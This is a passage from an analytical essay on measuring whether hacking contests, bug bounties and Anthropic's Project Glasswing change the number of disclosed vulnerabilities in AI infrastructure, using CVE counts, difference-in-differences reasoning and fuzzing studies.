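Childs gave a more specific example in 2017. Contestants had exploited use-after-free errors in browsers, especially Internet Explorer. Many other researchers then looked for such errors and reported them to ZDI, and Microsoft added protections that made many of them unusable in attacks. If this account is right, the contest first raised the number of reports and later helped to lower it, so a study's result would depend on which years it covered. Childs conceded that the errors might have become just as popular without the contest. ZDI's answer to whether software would have become more secure without Pwn2Own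 was "Possibly" (quoted in Engadget, 2018).

In 2018, China stopped its researchers from competing abroad, which created a chance to test whether contests change the number of disclosed vulnerabilities. Chinese teams had raised their share of Pwn2Own's prize money from 13% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2017, according to Lawfare. If the contest had been driving discovery, disclosures in the products those teams had targeted should have fallen relative to other products, but no study seems to have checked whether they did.

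*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) examines a later change, the 2021 Chinese rules that require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. It compares how often Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and Red Hat credited Chinese organisations before and after three dates in the rules' history. The effects were smaller and less consistent than one might expect. A study of the 2018 ban would be harder to interpret, because China started its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, in the same year. Chinese researchers could still win prizes for finding flaws, though foreign vendors may not have heard about every flaw.

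### Counts of AI vulnerabilities

Girnus and colleagues searched a database of 330,239 CVEs for AI-related keywords and had a language model check the matches. They found 6,086 that affected AI systems.

| Year | AI CVEs | Change from previous year | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 178 | | 0.95% |
| 2019 | 201 | +13% | 1.05% |
| 2020 | 194 | −3% | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 539 | +178% | 2.42% |
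| 2022 | 569 | +6% | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 692 | +22% | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | +129% | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | +35% | 4.42% |

The number of disclosed AI vulnerabilities grew much faster in 2024 than in 2025, when Pwn2Own added its AI category. This is only weak evidence that the AI category had no effect, because vendors took up to five months to patch the flaws from that contest and, according to Childs, researchers usually need about a year to catch up with new targets. Still, the table shows that the number more than doubled in a year when Pwn2Own had no AI category.

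Some of the fastest growth in CVEs in 2025 was in products that Pwn2Own had not listed. CVEs in MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools and data, rose from none to 95. Those in AI agents rose from 74 to 263 the year before Pwn2Own listed its first coding agents. CVEs in the category that includes inference servers grew by 76%, but those in language-model applications grew by 80%.

The contest's direct contribution is too small to see in yearly totals of AI CVEs. Contestants showed seven new flaws in AI products in Berlin in 2025, about 0.3% of that year's 2,130 AI CVEs. Even if CVEs arrived independently of one another, chance alone would typically move a total of that size by about 46. Girnus and colleagues forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 AI CVEs for 2026, and the 26 new AI flaws from that year's Berlin contest would be less than 1% of them. A contest could noticeably change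 the total only by prompting many disclosures beyond the flaws shown at the contest itself.

The totals are also a poor measure of vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. About half of the 6,086 CVEs concern graphics processors and other hardware, including some in NVIDIA drivers that people also use for games.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower definition. The researchers collected public vulnerability reports from late 2022 onwards for popular open-source projects used to build and run language models. They checked the reports by hand, which left 529 CVEs in 77 projects. The table shows some of the components.

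| Component | Projects | CVEs | CVEs per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and front ends | 21 | 210 | 10.0 |
| Logging and operations tools | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Agent frameworks | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Model serving | 9 | 21 | 2.3 |
| Gateway | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Vector databases | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |

The examples in the study have identifiers from 2023 and 2024, so it mostly describes the period before Pwn2Own's first AI category. Inference servers and vector databases, which made up most of Pwn2Own's 2025 AI list, had few disclosed flaws per project, so ZDI doesn't seem to have simply picked the kinds of product with the most known flaws. Among individual contest targets, Ollama had 17 CVEs, and the only gateway in the sample, apparently LiteLLM, had 10. Dify, an application builder that was on none of Pwn2Own's AI lists, also had 17.

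Contestants probably demonstrated only a minority of the Triton flaws disclosed after the contest. They showed four new flaws and had four collisions, which involved flaws that were already known. If each collision involved a single, different flaw, contestants showed eight in total, while NVIDIA published 22 Triton CVEs in August and September 2025. NVIDIA's own audit, which the contest's target list seems to have prompted, may account for many of the others.

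### How many CVEs came through huntr

Of the 529 CVEs in the supply-chain study, 348 (66%) came from huntr. Wang, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,497 public huntr reports, discarded those that were too old or concerned other software, and examined the remaining 397 by hand. When a flaw appeared in several sources, they counted it only under huntr. The 66% is therefore the share of flaws that appeared on huntr, some of which may also have been made public elsewhere.

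The figure of 348 is a minimum for huntr's total output, since it covers only part of the AI software on the platform and only the period before the study. Huntr doesn't seem to publish a total. Vulners, an independent vulnerability search service, listed 4,057 huntr entries by June 2026, but these are reports, and many may have no CVE. Some may also concern software unrelated to AI, which huntr covered until August 2023.

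Still, huntr, a standing bounty with low payments, was involved in far more disclosures than any contest. Suppose huntr supplied two-thirds of a product's CVEs and nobody replaced it after it stopped taking open-source reports in June 2026. The product's CVE count would then fall by a third even if a contest doubled the number from everyone else.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Products become targets while their use is growing. More users give researchers and attackers more reason to look for flaws, and developers introduce new flaws as they add features to meet demand. ZDI may also choose a product because it expects contestants to break it. Both the growth in use and this selection would raise the number of vulnerabilities disclosed after a product is listed, even if the prize had no effect.

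The number of CVEs also depends on who assigns them. Large vendors assign CVEs for their own products, while independent organisations assign them for researchers when a vendor does not. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that one independent organisation, VulDB, had assigned 44% of the CVEs for Chinese firms' products. If a young AI company starts assigning its own CVEs, it may begin to publish flaws that it used to fix quietly. Its count would then rise even if people found no more flaws than before.

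Some vulnerabilities are fixed without ever receiving an identifier. The Zero Day Initiative (2018) described a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine that could have led to code execution, but gave no CVE or ZDI number for it. A contest could prompt a vendor to fix many such flaws without changing the vendor's CVE count.

AI tools changed the counts more abruptly in 2026. According to Epoch AI (2026), notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June and about 2,500 in July. The July figure was roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws with little human help. Firefox went from 76 security fixes in March to 423 in April, an increase Mozilla attributed to its work with Anthropic and the model (Cyber Daily, 2026). Chrome had 378 CVEs by mid-May, compared with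 194 in all of 2025.

The Berlin contest took place in mid-May, so simply comparing disclosures in the months before and after it would lead us to credit the contest with much of the rise due to AI tools.

A contest can also change when a flaw becomes public without changing whether it does. Suppose researchers normally report four flaws in a product every half-year. Before a contest in May, they hold back two of the flaws they found that spring to use in the contest, and these become public when the vendor patches them in August. The count then triples from two in the first half-year to six in the second, even though researchers found no additional flaws.

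Vendors and rival teams can also shift reports to before a contest. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own 2017* (2017), VMware released two patches in the week before that year's contest, after several months without any. Engadget noted that the organisers also said teams had sometimes reported flaws to vendors beforehand in the hope of spoiling competitors' attacks. A count would place these reports before the contest, even though the contest caused them.

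For this reason, the period before a contest should end when the organiser announces the targets. Rapid7, a security company that competes at Pwn2Own, says the announcement usually comes about three months before the event. The period after the contest has to cover about five months to include slow patches, but by then the next contest may already have taken place, as happened in 2026.

### Comparing targets with other products

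A difference-in-differences study deals with some of these problems by comparing the change in contest targets with the change in similar products that were not targets. Suppose the targets go from an average of two CVEs per half-year to six, and the comparison products go from two to five. The estimated effect is

(6 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 1 additional CVE per target.

Comparing the targets only with their own past would have shown an increase of four disclosed vulnerabilities. Disclosures rose by three in products without a prize, so growing adoption or better tools probably explain three of the four.

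The method assumes that without the contest both groups would have changed by the same amount, and that the contest did not affect the comparison products. The second assumption is doubtful for AI infrastructure, because products share code and researchers can easily switch between them. The table gives four hypothetical situations that all produce the same observed counts of six for the targets and five for the comparison products.

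| Situation | Targets without the contest | Comparison products without the contest | Estimated effect per target | True effect per target | Extra CVEs per pair of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contest also prompts work on comparison products | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contest draws researchers away from comparison products | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
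| Organiser chose products with faster-growing counts | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second situation, a team that studies Ollama for the contest might also find a flaw in llama.cpp's code. Disclosures in the comparison group then rise too, and the estimate captures only half of the effect on the targets. In the third, researchers drop other products to work on the targets, so the estimate is positive even though the total number of disclosures hasn't changed.

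A study could reduce spillover by comparing the contest targets with products that contestants are unlikely to examine, such as accounting software. But those products haven't grown as rapidly as AI tools, and the comparison group is meant to account for that growth. vLLM is more similar to the targets, but researchers who study Triton or Ollama also have the skills to examine it, so spillover is more likely.

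The estimate would also be imprecise because there are few products to compare. If CVEs arrive independently, the variance of each count roughly equals its average. The variance of the estimate from one target and one comparison product is then about the sum of the four average counts, 2 + 6 + 2 + 5 = 15. With *n* products in each group, it falls to 15/*n*. Pwn2Own's three AI lists contained 15 different products, so the standard error would be about 1 and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 3. Halving the standard error would require 60 products in each group. The real uncertainty would be larger, because vendors often publish CVEs in batches.

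### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of a programme whose effects are easier to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared 13 participants, including Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, with 267 Chinese firms that could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled firms from its models in September 2025.

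The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026 and estimates

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error,

where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products published in a month, and access is 1 once a participating firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some firms always having more CVEs than others, and the month effect for changes that affect everyone. The estimate of β was 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. For the average participant, which had published 29 a month, this was about 36 more.

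Several checks support the result. When Mosk pretended that the programme had started a year earlier, the estimated effect was close to zero. Giving participants their own growth trend reduced the estimate only to 0.687. Mosk also tested whether the firms had just released a backlog. The rise came from flaws published within three months of the firm reserving an identifier, and the number published after a longer delay did not change. But a firm might not reserve an identifier until its patch is ready, so the delay doesn't show how long it had known about the flaw.

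The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison group. The estimate was 0.339, or a rise of about 40%, when the comparison was with 26 large non-Chinese firms. That comparison ended in May, before Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, so it missed the summer months when the estimated effect was largest. The non-Chinese firms may also have had better AI tools than the Chinese ones. Either explanation makes the size of the effect less certain than the first estimate suggests, though a substantial increase seems likely.

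Mosk also found the kind of spillover that would complicate a study of contests. Researchers outside the programme had no access to the model. Those who had worked only on the participants' products in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in those products after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' products. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. If some of them moved to Chinese products, the programme raised the comparison group's count, and the main estimate is too low.

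Total outside reports to the participants still roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024. These newcomers reported four times as many flaws as before, while people already credited in 2024 reported about twice as many. A study that followed only researchers who had specialised in the participants' products would have shown a decline. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose more sharply, from about four per firm each month to 32, which is the clearest sign that access to the model led to new discoveries.

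A contest doesn't exclude anyone as clearly as Anthropic excluded Chinese firms, and its effect is probably much smaller. A study of contests could still use some of these methods, such as false starting dates and records of who found each flaw. It would also have to account for Glasswing, which launched five weeks before the Berlin contest of May 2026 opened. NVIDIA and Anthropic took part in Glasswing, and they make four of the contest's 13 AI targets.

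### Discovery without prizes

Researchers also find flaws in AI infrastructure without a contest or a bounty. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two inference servers, vLLM and SGLang, in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, varies the timing and combination of many valid requests, because some failures appear only when several users share a server. When something looks wrong, GRIEF replays the requests under controlled conditions and checks whether the model's normal randomness could explain it.

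After eight-hour runs on each server, GRIEF had found 15 potential vulnerabilities. The developers had confirmed ten, and two had CVEs, with more requests pending. One flaw let data from one user's request contaminate another user's answer. Another let a single user delay the start of other people's answers by a factor of 1,361 and then stop them altogether. Neither flaw would have qualified for a prize in Berlin, where entries had to run code. Pwn2Own's lists didn't include either server, so work like this would raise the count in a comparison group for reasons unrelated to the contest.

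Fuzzing can also help interpret a lack of entries. No contestant attacked llama.cpp in Berlin in 2026. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) spent 24 hours fuzzing the part of llama.cpp that reads model files. They ran more than 12 million tests without a crash, which is some evidence that this part is hard to break. But when they tested how the server separates users, they found that one logged-in user could restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials. llama.cpp therefore had a serious flaw despite the lack of entries, though the flaw did not meet the contest's conditions.

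### What a higher count means

A rise in CVEs can mean that more people are examining the code, that the code has become worse, or both. Suppose one product has 100 flaws and researchers find 10% of them, while another has 50 and researchers find 40%. The second product has twice as many CVEs (20 compared with 10) but a third as many undiscovered flaws (30 compared with 90). Closer examination largely explains the jump in AI CVEs in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's audits of TensorFlow, a library for building and training models.

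A flaw that attackers were about to use also counts the same as one that nobody would ever have exploited. Severity scores help a little in telling them apart. Of 35 AI flaws that researchers had submitted to ZDI, eight (23%) were critical, compared with 11% of the AI CVEs that had a severity score. Nearly half of the AI CVEs had no score, and with only 35 ZDI flaws, the underlying share of critical ones could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 39%. ZDI also chooses what to buy, so the difference doesn't show that its payments led people to find worse flaws.

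The age of a flaw is more informative. If contestants mostly find flaws that have survived for years, as in Redis, they are probably adding discoveries that other people's searches had missed. If they mostly find flaws introduced in the latest release, the developers or someone else might have caught them soon anyway. Researchers can often date a flaw in an open-source project from the history of the code. For closed products they need a substitute, such as the number of affected versions, which Mosk used.

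Time to patch matters because users remain exposed until a fix exists, but public records rarely include the dates needed to measure it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Only 15.7% had a dated record of a patch, and none had the date the flaw was reported to the vendor. ZDI's advisories give this date, so time to patch is easier to measure for contest flaws than for most of the flaws a study would compare them with. Mosk used ZDI's records to check whether the Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws more slowly as their disclosures doubled, and found no sign that they did.

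A patch also protects only those who install it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues checked 63,243 publicly reachable language-model services and found that 45.6% were running versions with at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. If operators don't update, an additional disclosure might help attackers more than it helps the operators.

The most relevant outcome is whether attackers would have found the same flaws, and the share of flaws exploited can be a misleading measure of this. After Glasswing launched, the share of participants' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from an earlier level of 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share would fall if attackers were never going to use the additional flaws, so the fall alone doesn't show that the programme prevented attacks. The results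 do suggest that disclosing many more flaws didn't lead to more exploitation.

The dates of attacks are also unreliable. For 1,041 of the vulnerabilities that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, the earliest recorded date of exploitation was a day when a large batch of entries was added to a catalogue. The attacks had begun earlier, often by years. A study of contests would also have very few attacks to count. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 1% of all vulnerabilities within two or three months of publication. At that rate, the expected number of exploited flaws among the 26 new AI flaws from Berlin in 2026 is about 0.26, so even a contest that prevented every such attack would have no visible effect on the exploitation figures.
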